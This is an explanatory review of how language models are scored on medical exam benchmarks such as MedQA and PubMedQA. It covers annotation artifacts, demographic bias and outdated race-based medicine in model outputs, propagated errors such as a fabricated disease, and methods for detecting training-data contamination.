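# Training-data and benchmark artifacts in medical question answering by language models

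## How are language models tested on medical questions, and what is an artifact?

Researchers usually use multiple-choice exams to measure how well language models answer medical questions. A typical question is "Which of the following ultrasound findings has the highest association with aneuploidy?" Aneuploidy is an abnormal number of chromosomes. The question text is the stem, and the four possible answers, called options, are choroid plexus cyst, nuchal translucency, cystic hygroma and single umbilical artery. The answer key is the option recorded as correct, here cystic hygroma, and each wrong option is a distractor. The chance level, which is the accuracy expected from random guessing, is 25% with four options.

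*Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2022) includes this question as a sample from a large collection of Indian exam questions. All four findings occur more often with aneuploidy, so a student has to know which link is the strongest. A model that picks cystic hygroma gets the same score whether it learned which link is strongest, saw the question in its training text, or used a clue in the wording.

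### From training text to a score

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the text so far. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Its developers start from a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) mentions all of Wikipedia, thousands of books and numerous websites. At each point in this text, the training software compares the model's prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that word a little more probable. This procedure doesn't distinguish medical facts from habits of medical writing, so the model tends to pick up either one if it makes the next word easier to predict.

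There are two common ways to get a multiple-choice answer from a language model. One, used by Hendrycks and colleagues, is to end the prompt with "Answer:" and compare the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D. The most probable letter counts as the answer, even if the model would have written something else. The other way is to let the model write a reply and use a second program to search it for the letter.

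The grading program can make mistakes. In early trials of *Medmarks*, a suite of 30 medical benchmarks, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) found that their grader marked right answers wrong because of formatting. Small models and medically tuned ones caused most of the problems, but even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when the prompt asked for a short answer. The repaired grader accepts the letter, the exact text of the option, or both, and tries to account for negation, since a reply that rules out option B also contains a B. An extreme case is the 2.65% score for Cohere's Command R+ on the *MedQA* leaderboard, a public ranking that the evaluation company Vals AI ran until 2026. Blind guessing would score about 25%, so the low score most likely reflects missing answer letters, which Vals AI says it had trouble with, rather than medical knowledge.

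### Five benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with recorded answers, which researchers use to score and compare models. Five are common in medicine.

Most headline results come from MedQA. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced the dataset, which uses questions in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). The English part has 12,723 questions, including 1,273 in the test set. According to the paper's appendix, the team scraped them from three exam-preparation websites (Medbullets, AMBOSS and Lecturio), and they are a mix of real and mock exam questions, all free to read online. Other papers often give the national licensing board as the source. Most question stems are long. In a sample of 100, 98 described a patient and then asked for a diagnosis, a treatment, a test or a mechanism. To stay within fair-use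 law, the team shuffled the options and deleted one wrong option at random, which left four. A five-option version is also in use.

The aneuploidy question comes from *MedMCQA*, a set of 193,155 four-option questions that Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu (2022) collected from Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training and from mock tests for those exams. The question stems average about 13 tokens, and most ask for a single fact. Because exams tend to repeat their questions, they split the data by exam. The mock tests became the training set, and the real papers of two national exams became the development set (4,183 questions) and the test set (6,150). They also kept near-duplicates out of the development and test sets. The test set's answers are not public, so researchers often report scores on the development set or a sample of it.

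*PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) takes its questions from biomedical papers whose title is a question, rather than from exams. One example is "Do preoperative statins reduce atrial fibrillation after coronary artery bypass grafting?" The model gets the title and the abstract without its conclusion, and has to answer yes, no or maybe. Two medical students labelled 1,000 such items, 500 of which serve as the test set. Random guessing gives 33%, but always answering "yes" gives 55.2% on the labelled items. A score of 80% on PubMedQA is therefore about 25 points better than always giving the same answer, while on MedQA, where the correct answers are spread fairly evenly across the four letters, it is more than 50 points better.

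MMLU is a general test with 15,908 questions in 57 subjects. Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, including USMLE practice questions. Singhal and colleagues selected six subjects as medical: anatomy, clinical knowledge, college medicine, medical genetics, professional medicine and college biology. Together these have 1,089 test questions, each with four options. Singhal and colleagues combined them with MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and some sets of consumer health questions to form MultiMedQA, which became the standard benchmark for medical models.

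MedBullets is the newest and smallest of the five. For *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2024) collected 308 questions in the style of the later USMLE steps from links that the Medbullets study site had posted on X between April 2022 and December 2023. They released a four-option and a five-option version, on which GPT-4 scored 66.2% and 60.7% respectively. It had scored 78.6% on the four-option MedQA. Chen and colleagues attributed the gap between the two four-option scores to MedBullets having newer and harder questions.

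### Scores in 2026

The best system of 2020 scored 36.7% on MedQA. Google's Flan-PaLM scored 67.6% in 2022, and GPT-4 scored about 86% in 2023. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested fourteen models on four of the benchmarks in September 2026. The table gives the best score on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Questions scored | Answer format | Chance level | Best model | Human reference |
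|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | four options | 25% | 94.7% | 87% |
| MedMCQA | 1,000 (sample) | four options | 25% | 83.8% | 90% |
| PubMedQA | 500 | yes, no, maybe | 33% | 81.6% | 78% |
| MedBullets | 303 | four options | 25% | 89.1% | none |

Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna tied for first place on both MedQA and MedMCQA. The comparison included no Claude or Gemini models, so the top scores here may not be the highest overall.

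The human column combines different kinds of scores. The 90% for MedMCQA is the average for merit candidates, who scored highly in the real exams, and the 78% for PubMedQA is one person's score. The 87% for MedQA matches the figure that Hendrycks and colleagues give for a USMLE candidate at the 95th percentile. The MedQA paper itself chose not to report a human score because examinees vary so much. A model described as "above expert level" on MedQA has therefore scored higher than a very good exam candidate.

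In April 2026 the top score on Vals AI's MedQA leaderboard was 96.5%, and thirteen models scored above 95%. The company then archived the test as saturated, meaning that leading models score so close to the top that the test no longer separates them. OpenAI's o1 ranked first, four places above GPT 5.4, which is several generations newer. With 2,000 questions, sampling error alone is close to one percentage point in either direction at that level, so the order is weak evidence of which model is better. The 2,000 questions were drawn at random from all of MedQA. Since the official test set has only 1,273, at least 727 of them must come from the parts that other teams use to train and tune models.

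Leading models have saturated MedQA, but this is not true of all models or all benchmarks. Across the models that Warner and colleagues tested, the average score was 78% on MedQA, 66% on MedMCQA and only about 24% on MedXpertQA, a harder set of expert-level questions. Scores on PubMedQA have barely changed since GPT-4 scored 81.2% in 2023. This could be because models still misread research abstracts, or because some of the questions or answer keys are faulty, a possibility discussed in a later section.

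### Artifacts

What a 95% score on MedQA means depends on the test's construct validity, psychologists' term for the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) applies this idea to medical benchmarks, checks several popular ones against real clinical data and reports significant gaps. Benchmarks outside medicine have similar problems. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, found that only about half of the papers discussed the validity of their own test, and that nearly all had at least one weakness.

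An artifact is a pattern left by how people collected a text or built a test, which a model can reproduce or exploit without the knowledge the test is meant to measure. When such a pattern lets a model pick the right option without solving the question as intended, it is called a shortcut. Contamination is the presence of benchmark questions or answers in the training data. A test can lack construct validity even without artifacts, for example because it measures textbook recall when a hospital needs to assess bedside judgment.

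The term "artifact" comes from work on a simpler task, natural language inference, in which a program reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. Researchers built a large dataset for this task, called SNLI, by showing premises to paid online workers and asking them to write one hypothesis of each kind. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple word-counting classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67% right without reading any premises, while always giving the most common label would get 34%. The classifier could do this because the workers wrote in predictable ways. Their contradictions often used "nobody" or "no", or described someone sleeping, and their hypotheses that followed from the premise often replaced a specific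 word such as "dog" with a general one such as "animal". Removing part of the question to see how much a model's score drops is now called a partial-input test.

Gururangan and colleagues also re-evaluated three strong models of the time. The best scored 86.5% overall, but 93.4% on the items that a classifier that never saw the premise had solved and 72.7% on the rest. The models could therefore do part of the task, but less of it than the overall score suggested. Gururangan and colleagues also stressed that artifacts skew the dataset as a whole without making any single item wrong, and that deleting the easy items can create a new skew.

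Test items written by doctors can also contain artifacts. MedNLI is a clinical version of the same task, with premises from the records of intensive-care patients and hypotheses written by physicians. *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain* (Romanov and Shivade, 2018), which introduced MedNLI, reported that a classifier could reach a score of 61.9 from the hypothesis alone. *MedNLI Is Not Immune* (Herlihy and Rudinger, 2021) reported 62.6%, against a baseline of 33.3%, and explained why. When asked for a false statement about a very sick patient, the physicians tended to write that something was fine, such as a normal heart rhythm or no history of cancer. Of the pairs that fit this pattern, 83.8% were contradictions. For a statement that might be true, the physicians often gave a common cause, such as smoking or obesity. The same simple classifier did worse (51%)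 when Herlihy and Rudinger gave it the premise as well.

These results do not automatically carry over to today's exam scores, because both classifiers learned their cues from thousands of labelled examples from the same dataset. Hendrycks and colleagues designed MMLU without a large training set partly for this reason, hoping that a model given at most five worked examples could not learn the test's quirks. The argument is fair but has weakened over time. MedQA and MedMCQA come with large training sets, and the web is full of exam questions, so a model can be exposed to the conventions of medical exams long before anyone tests it.

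Some artifacts come from the training text, because people write about some topics more than others, repeat errors, and copy exam questions from site to site. Others come from the test and depend on how its makers wrote the distractors, which option they deleted, and how the grader reads a reply. Either kind can raise a score, as contamination and the MedNLI cues do.

Either kind of artifact can also lower a model's score. On the test side, models lost points for correct answers because of the grading failures in Warner and colleagues' study. To look at the effect of training text, Vals AI inserted racial stereotypes into MedQA question stems without changing the right answers, and models did the same or worse. One response attributed a Black patient's fatigue to low vitamin D, citing skin pigmentation and diet, and chose the wrong blood test. Vals AI suggests unbalanced training text as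 one possible cause, though the extra irrelevant sentences might have lowered accuracy by themselves.

The order of models can also change from one evaluation to another. On the Vals AI leaderboard, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 43.3% on MedQA, well below the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B at 62.6%. Nananukul and Kejriwal got 89.9% for Maverick and 67.5% for the small model. Neither source explains the reversal, but a 46-point difference for one model on one dataset is far too large to come from the choice of questions. The prompt, the hosting and the grading are more likely causes. Training data can have a similar effect. In *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) point to Meerkat-7B, which gained 18.6% on medical benchmarks after training on synthetic exam questions, while Meditron-7B gained 4% from a much larger and better clinical corpus. They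 take this as a sign that practice with the exam format raises scores more than training on medical text does. However, some of Meerkat's questions came from medical textbooks, so it may have learned some medicine too.

Artifacts affect a model's caution as well as its accuracy. Abstention means declining to choose an answer, either by picking an option such as "I don't know" or by saying that the question has no answer as it stands. It differs from refusal, where the model declines because of a safety or scope rule, although some studies count refusals as abstentions and others count them as errors. The standard exam benchmarks offer no way to abstain, so a model that declines scores zero, while one that guesses at random among four options scores 25% on average. Answering "maybe" in PubMedQA is not abstention, because it is a judgment about the evidence and is marked right or wrong like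 any other answer.

A model that is allowed to abstain may still fail to do so when the evidence is insufficient. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, studied programs that check scientific claims against evidence and may answer "not enough information". They trained one on examples where the evidence field held only a placeholder. It then gave that answer for every such placeholder, so it would have looked perfectly cautious on a test made up only of placeholders. But when the field held related text that did not settle the claim, it gave that answer in none of the 54 cases that human reviewers had confirmed, and instead confidently called the claims supported or refuted.

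## Which patterns and errors do models take from their training text?

A language model learns from its training text how often words and ideas appear together. A doctor weighing up a diagnosis needs to know how often a disease occurs in patients. These frequencies can differ widely because people write about what is rare, new, alarming or on the syllabus, and rarely publish reports on ordinary colds.

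### Text rates and clinic rates

Suppose doctors easily confuse a common disease with a rare one. Of 10,000 clinic patients who have one or the other, 9,900 have the common disease and 100 have the rare one. Authors find both equally interesting, so 10,000 written cases contain 5,000 of each. A new patient has a set of findings that occurs in 50% of people with the rare disease and 10% of people with the common one, so the findings favour the rare disease 5 to 1.

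| Source of the rates | Common disease with these findings | Rare disease with these findings | Probability of the rare disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 990 of 9,900 | 50 of 100 | 50 / 1,040, about 5% |
| Text | 500 of 5,000 | 2,500 of 5,000 | 2,500 / 3,000, about 83% |

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a disease before the findings by the strength of the findings. Here, the odds of the rare disease rise from 1:99 to 5:99 in the clinic, but from 1:1 to 5:1 in the text. A reader who took the starting odds from the text would weigh the findings correctly but name the wrong disease for about 95% of clinic patients with these findings, even if every sentence in the text were true.

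Real models are more complex than the reader in this example. They can also learn from textbooks that say some diseases are rare. After pretraining, developers train models further, often on human ratings of their answers, and this can change what a model writes. The example therefore shows how an error could arise, but researchers would have to measure whether it does.

### Counting diseases and demographics

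Most measurements concern race and gender, because researchers can search for those words and compare the counts with health statistics. In *Seeds of Stereotypes*, Hansen, Andersen and colleagues (2024) searched RedPajama for mentions of 18 diseases and counted the race and gender words within 50 words of each mention. RedPajama is an open collection of 1.2 trillion tokens that imitates the training text of Meta's first Llama model.

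Only about 8% of the disease mentions had a race word nearby. Of those race words, 45.7% referred to Black people, who make up about 12% of the US population. Another 37.7% referred to white people, who make up 57.8% of the population, and 7.9% to Hispanic people, who make up 18.7%. Part of the excess for Black people may be a counting error, because "black" is also a colour. Hansen and colleagues also note that authors often treat white as the default and mention a patient's race only when it is something else. That habit would over-represent Black patients in the text for a reason unrelated to disease.

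*Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) compared how diseases are linked to demographic groups in training text, in language models and among real patients. The text was The Pile, an 825-gigabyte English collection, and the main models tested were Pythia and Mamba, two families trained only on The Pile. For 89 diseases, the researchers counted how often each demographic group appeared within 250 tokens of the disease name. They then measured how strongly each model favoured each group in ten sentence templates, such as "[Disease] patients are usually [Demographic Group] in America". For 15 of the diseases, they could also rank the groups by real prevalence, using a US national health survey.

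Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 when they agree on every pair, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. Tau between the models' rankings and real prevalence was near zero at every model size. The text also reflected prevalence poorly. White was the most frequently mentioned group for 87 of the 89 diseases, while in the survey data Indigenous people often had the highest rate.

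The models follow the text less closely than the mechanism would predict. Their rankings usually matched the text counts better than real prevalence, especially for gender. But the racial group that a model ranked highest was often not the one the text mentioned most, and larger models followed the gender counts less closely than small ones did. The models ranked Hispanic people second from last for almost every disease, while the text counts put Indigenous people in that position for 86 of 89 diseases. The paper's introduction overstates the match when it describes the model scores as aligned with the corpus.

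The method may explain some of the mismatch. A phrase such as "white blood cells" counted as a mention of white people, because the software that could have filtered it out was too slow for a corpus of this size. A rare phrase such as "Pacific Islander" probably gets a low score in almost any sentence, whatever the disease. So *Cross-Care* shows that these models' associations did not track real prevalence, but not that simple word counts explain those associations.

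The same was true of models with more varied training. Across versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen1.5, no tau exceeded 0.33 and the median was −0.05. Extra training on medical text or human preferences did not bring the rankings closer to reality. However, Llama and Mistral models favoured women when the template was in Chinese and men when it was in French, although both versions were about patients in America.

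Stronger evidence comes from experiments that change the training corpus and compare the models' answers. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) tested whether a patient's demographics altered models' tendency to prescribe opioids. It compared models trained on HC4, a new healthcare collection of 89 billion tokens, with models trained on general web text. The HC4 models overprescribed for American Indian and Middle Eastern patients, among others, and underprescribed for elderly people. Models trained on web text had different patterns. This supports a causal link between corpus and answers, but the patterns also varied with the model's architecture and often could not be predicted from the corpus.

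### Stereotyped patients

The training text of models in public use is usually secret, so researchers can only examine the output. In *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to write short patient descriptions (vignettes) for 18 diagnoses. For each diagnosis, they ran ten differently worded prompts 100 times each, producing 1,000 vignettes.

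Women and people of African ancestry have a higher risk of sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. Of the 1,000 sarcoidosis patients GPT-4 generated, 966 were Black and 810 were Black women. For rheumatoid arthritis, which is also more common in women, 97% of the patients with a stated gender were female. GPT-4 generally underrepresented Hispanic and Asian patients, except for hepatitis B and tuberculosis, where it overrepresented them. Asking GPT-4 to consider the real prevalence changed little, and asking it to avoid bias made it overrepresent women and Black patients for every disease.

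The vignettes show that GPT-4 was a bad source of varied teaching cases, which is what Zack and colleagues were testing. They do not show what percentages GPT-4 would have given if asked for them. A person asked to describe one patient with sarcoidosis may sensibly choose a typical one. If the same person did this 1,000 times, all the patients would look alike, even if the person knew the true rates.

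They also do not show that word frequency was the cause. Hansen and colleagues compared their counts with GPT-4's vignettes and found mixed results. Their text slightly over-represented Black patients with hypertension, and GPT-4 over-represented them massively. Hispanic patients with tuberculosis were under-represented in the text, but GPT-4 over-represented them. A model might learn a strong association from a small part of the text, or through a third idea such as poverty, and a count of neighbouring words would miss both.

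Two years later, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the vignette experiment in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, using o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which generate a chain of reasoning before answering. They produced 36,000 vignettes, specified a US population, and counted a disease as misrepresented when at least one group's share was off by more than 20 percentage points.

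| Model | Diseases misrepresented by race | Diseases misrepresented by gender | Median excess of Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (earlier study) | 12 of 18 | 12 of 18 | 15 points |
| o3-mini | 14 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 44 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16 of 18 | 12 of 18 | 31 points |

The newer models were no better than GPT-4, and for race they look worse, though the GPT-4 figures come from the older publication, not a new run. Docking and colleagues sampled 20 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 and found phrases such as "more prevalent in" but no rates, which would fit a model that always picks the typical patient. Both newer models date from early 2025, so the result may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

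### Does the stereotype change the diagnosis?

In a second, more exam-like experiment, Zack and colleagues used 19 expert-written cases from NEJM Healer, a tool for teaching diagnosis. They chose cases in which the patient's race and gender should not affect the list of likely diseases. They then changed only the race or gender and asked GPT-4 for a ranked list of diagnoses, 25 times for each version.

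In seven of the 19 cases, the change significantly altered the rank of the correct diagnosis. One case described a sexually active teenager with a sore throat, and the correct answer was infectious mononucleosis. GPT-4 ranked it first for every White patient, but for only 42 of 50 Black men, 32 of 50 Hispanic men and 32 of 50 Asian men. For the other men in these groups, it ranked gonorrhoea of the throat first. Nothing else in the case differed, so the change must have affected the answers. GPT-4 was not simply applying real disease rates, because it did not rank the correct disease higher more often for the groups in which that disease is more common. It is plausible that the training text caused the shift, but the experiment could not test this.

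Later evidence on diagnosis is mixed. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (2026) reports 108 comparisons between racial groups for three models given text input. GPT-5 had no significant differences. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had three and Gemini 2.5 Flash had one, all small, with odds ratios between 0.87 and 1.10. At the usual 5% threshold, about five of 108 comparisons would be significant by chance alone, so these four are not evidence of bias unless the p-values were already corrected for multiple comparisons.

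Some studies do report demographic bias. In a 2025 study, Omar, Soffer and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, varying details such as race, income and housing while keeping the symptoms the same. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* summarises the outcome as a potential for misdiagnosis and harm. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (2025), a systematic review, found 11 studies of racial bias, several of which reported little or none, including one on GPT-4's diagnostic accuracy. Whether a model shows bias seems to depend on the task. Models that write stereotyped vignettes may still rank diagnoses fairly when the findings are clear.

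### Formulas that medicine has dropped

Training text also contains medicine that is no longer standard. Doctors estimate kidney function from a blood test for creatinine, a waste product of muscle, and for years the formula included an adjustment for Black patients. US kidney organisations removed race from the formula in 2021. Older textbooks, lecture notes and web pages still contain the old version, and a model trained to predict the next word gets no signal that it has been replaced.

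In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (2023), Omiye, Lester and colleagues tested ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude between May and August 2023. Four physicians wrote nine questions about discredited racial formulas and beliefs, and the team asked each model every question five times. Two physicians checked every response.

All four models gave some race-based answers. When asked how to calculate kidney function, ChatGPT and GPT-4 sometimes recommended the old race adjustment, even though the question did not mention race. They sometimes justified it with a false claim about Black people's muscle mass. In one answer about lung capacity, GPT-4 put normal values for Black people 10–15% lower than for white people. The answers about lung capacity were sound when the question did not mention race. All the models described a racial difference in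 skin thickness that does not exist, but they correctly rejected the claim that white people have larger brains.

Omiye and colleagues suggest that the models learned from old or biased text, and that later training with human feedback may have corrected the most notorious claims. That would explain why the models answered the brain question well and the kidney question badly. The researchers could not check this because the companies do not disclose how they train their models.

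Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases*, put the same nine questions to Google's medical models Med-PaLM and Med-PaLM 2. The newer model answered the questions on lung capacity, brain size and the genetic basis of race without inappropriate racial content, but it still showed some of the behaviour that Omiye and colleagues had described. These results are good evidence that outdated medical ideas could survive training in 2023 and 2024. All of these models are now several generations old, though, so we can infer little from them about how a current chatbot would answer.

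### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

A nonsense phrase is easier to trace to its source than a medical belief, because thousands of documents repeat the belief. One such phrase is "vegetative electron microscopy", which does not exist, although scanning electron microscopy is a real technique for imaging surfaces. According to Retraction Watch (2025), a Russian chemist who uses a pseudonym noticed the phrase in a published paper and commented on it online in November 2022. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who hunts for fraudulent papers, then found more examples and suggested that the phrase came from a 1959 article printed in two columns. In that article, "vegetative" stands directly opposite "electron microscopy", so a program that read straight across the page would join them.

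Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) traced the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, an article for The Conversation. The phrase appeared in the English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019. The Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot, which suggests a translation error. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers with the phrase. Springer Nature had retracted one in 2024, after an investigation that also raised other concerns. Elsevier at first defended the wording in one of its journals as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", but later issued a correction.

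Snoswell and colleagues tested whether language models had learned the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" by giving them snippets of the original papers to continue. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 also produced it, but the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The 17 most probable continuations from one version of GPT-3.5 all contained it.

This shows that several models could reproduce the phrase when given text that led up to it, but not that they would bring it up in answer to an ordinary question about microscopes. A model that has memorised a badly scanned page might produce the phrase only when completing that page. Snoswell and colleagues inferred the source by comparing what is publicly known about each model's training data, and concluded that the most likely route was Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages.

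Whether models then spread the phrase to new papers is even less certain. It is reasonable to suspect they did, because the phrase became more frequent in the 2020s, when researchers began to write with AI tools. But the 2017 and 2019 papers are older than GPT-3, and authors can also copy from one another or repeat the same translation error.

### A disease that nobody has

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented bixonimania, an eyelid condition supposedly caused by blue light from screens, and described it in blog posts and preprints (papers published without peer review). In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she listed the warnings she had left for readers. She had given the main author a name that translates roughly as "the Lying Loser", written in the methods section that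 the paper is made up, and thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise in the acknowledgements.

Chatbots described bixonimania, an invented disease, as real. Gadget Review's *AI Chatbots Confidently Diagnosed a Disease That Doesn’t Exist* reports that Microsoft's Copilot called it a "rare condition" on April 13, 2024, that Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light, and that Perplexity gave prevalence rates. ChatGPT suggested it to users with eyelid symptoms. In Osmanovic Thunström's own tests, it came up only after she had ruled out more ordinary causes such as allergy and conjunctivitis. Three researchers in India also cited the preprints in a paper in the journal Cureus. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that the journal later retracted the paper.

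Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment to show how text travels through Common Crawl into a model, but some chatbots may have found the preprint through web search instead. Copilot and Perplexity search the web and build their answers from the pages they find, so they can repeat a preprint that was never in any training text. Gadget Review reports that the chatbots repeated the claim within weeks, which is quick for a new model to be trained and released but enough time for a search engine to index a page. Osmanovic Thunström mentions live web access as one of the weaknesses. Testing the same models with search switched off would separate the two explanations, but the published accounts describe no such test.

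Whether the chatbot's false medical information came from its training text or from live web pages hardly matters to a patient, but it does matter for an exam score. Researchers normally run medical benchmarks without web search, so an error that comes only from live pages would never appear in the results.

### Would an exam benchmark notice?

Errors that do come from training can also fail to show up in a benchmark score, partly because each of the 1,273 questions in the MedQA test set is worth only about 0.08 percentage points. A model that uses the old kidney formula might get one or two more questions wrong, which would lower its score by far less than the sampling error. It might also get none wrong, because a benchmark usually asks each question once, and some of the faulty answers that Omiye and colleagues found appeared in only some of the five runs.

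The exam format hides other errors. Exam writers do not offer "vegetative electron microscopy" as an option, so a model has no chance to use it on a multiple-choice question. Exams also present each patient in only one version, and Zack and colleagues found the mononucleosis result only by comparing versions. GPT-4 did not do consistently worse for any one group across their cases, so each group's average could look fair even when individual cases did not. Benchmarks can reveal such effects if someone alters them, as Vals AI did when it added racial stereotypes to MedQA questions.

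Some text patterns might even raise a score. Suppose an exam featured the rare and the common disease from the invented example equally often. The text rates would then be the right ones, and choosing the rare disease would earn the mark in 83% of the questions with those findings, although it would be wrong for most clinic patients. Stereotypes could work in the same way. If exam writers tend to make their sarcoidosis patients Black women, a model that has learned this association has a shortcut. Both effects are plausible, but none of the studies above measured them on MedQA or a similar test. (Copies of the exam questions in the training text are a separate way to gain marks, and the subject of the next section.)

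A good score on a medical benchmark is weak evidence that a model's training text was accurate. Researchers reported in 2025 that models trained on some medical misinformation were more likely to spread medical errors, yet matched models trained without it on the open benchmarks that developers routinely use for medical models.

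## How much of a medical score comes from having seen the questions before?

A model that has seen an exam question and its answer in training may be able to repeat the answer without using any medical knowledge. This contamination is the most familiar objection to a score like 95% on MedQA. It is hard to measure because most companies keep their training text secret and a remembered answer looks the same as a reasoned one. In the most detailed experiment on current models, the detectable effect was one or two percentage points, but the method would miss some kinds of memorization.

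### How exam questions reach a model

Exam questions spread online because students want them. The MedQA questions were free to read online from the start, and the full dataset, with answers, is now on public hosting sites. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) searched the web for questions from twelve general multiple-choice benchmarks. Questions from student exams turned up more often than most others, many of them as flashcards or on tutoring sites. A web crawler collecting pretraining data will pick up these copies too, unless developers filter them out.

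A web page that contains an exam question may not contain the answer. For *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) ran a web search for each question in the autumn 2023 edition of the LEK, the final exam for medical graduates in Poland. An AI grader judged that 169 of the 194 pages it checked contained the question or an equivalent one, but only 36 contained the correct answer. Many of the pages seemed to belong to paid study sites that hide the answers. For the PES, a specialist exam with far less study material, no top search result had both the question and the answer. Training on pages without the answers would expose a model to the questions but not show it which options are correct.

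Test questions can also enter the training data through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers of medical models often fine-tune on the official training questions of MedQA and MedMCQA. This is legitimate, but some benchmarks reuse questions from others, so a developer can follow the rules of one benchmark and still train on the test questions of another. *MedPsy* (2026), which presents a family of small medical models, reports that some MedQA training questions also appear in the test set of MedXpertQA, and that MedMCQA training questions overlap with the test set of AfriMedQA. The *MedPsy* team removed the few overlapping test questions before scoring its models. It found them by matching text against its own fine-tuning data, so the check does not cover pretraining data.

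### Searching the corpus and the web

When a training corpus is open, researchers can search it for test questions. In *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) searched Dolma, an open corpus of 3.1 trillion tokens, for eight-word sequences from medical questions. They reported contamination of 99.2% for the MedQA test set and 34.1% for the MedMCQA questions.

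Those percentages probably overstate the copying, at least for MedQA. Its stems often run to more than a hundred words and use stock phrases such as "comes to the emergency department because of chest pain". A MedMCQA stem has about 13 tokens, so it contains only a few eight-word sequences. If one match was enough to count a question as overlapping, nearly every long question would count, whether or not anyone had copied it. Overlap can also do little to raise a model's score. In the same paper, OLMo-1.7-7B, a small model trained only on Dolma, scored 31% on the MedQA questions, about six points above chance.

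Removing the copies and training again is a stronger test. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project on building better pretraining corpora, searched for pages that contained the last sentence of an MMLU question and at least one of its options. It deleted the matching text and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the rest. That model did no worse on MMLU than the model trained on the full corpus. This is good evidence that the copies did not raise that model's score, though a larger model might memorise more from the same pages. The search also flagged many passages that were not copies, and it would miss translated or reworded questions.

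When a model's training data is secret, researchers can search the web instead. Balepur and colleagues entered each question and its correct answer into Google and had GPT-5 judge whether the results contained the item. When this method flagged a question, human annotators agreed 86% of the time, but it missed many questions that the annotators could find. It found 45% of the sampled MMLU questions. Ten models averaged 85% on those questions and 75% on the rest.

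The questions found online may be easier than the rest, which could explain a ten-point gap even without contamination. On eight of the twelve benchmarks, the models did slightly worse on the questions that were online. One of the eight was TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, where the tool found 47% of the questions online. Leaving out all the questions found online did not change the ranking of the ten models. The audit included no specialised medical benchmark, although MMLU has some medical subjects.

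A web search can also find pages that a model never read, because they are newer than the model or its developers filtered them out, and it can miss pages that the model did read. In tests by Balepur and colleagues, judgments based on Google matched those of human annotators 71% of the time, compared with 58% for Tavily, the service used in the Polish audit. That audit may therefore have missed pages that contain answers.

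### Completing a hidden text

Researchers can also test for memorization by giving a model the first half of a question and asking for the second half. A program then counts how many single-character edits would turn the output into the real text. *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) applied this test to several models. Some open models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B, had much higher similarity scores than OpenAI's models, and some reproduced MMLU questions with over 95% of the characters correct.

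A near-perfect copy of a long question is strong evidence that the model has seen it. Lower similarity is harder to interpret, and a manual review attributed some of the high similarity scores on MedMCQA to standard medical wording. The test also misses a model that remembers the right answer but cannot recite the question. A developer might train a model not to recite text, so the low similarity scores of OpenAI's models do not prove that their training data excluded the questions.

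Nananukul and Kejriwal added a comparison that helps account for standard wording. They gave twelve models the first half of each of 180 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets. One prompt named the dataset and asked for the exact text, while the other only called the text a medical exam question. A model that had memorised the dataset should do better when the prompt names it. The average similarity to the real text was 22.4 with the name and 22.3 without it, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. Only 10 of the 2,160 completions with the name were nearly word for word, compared with 4 without it.

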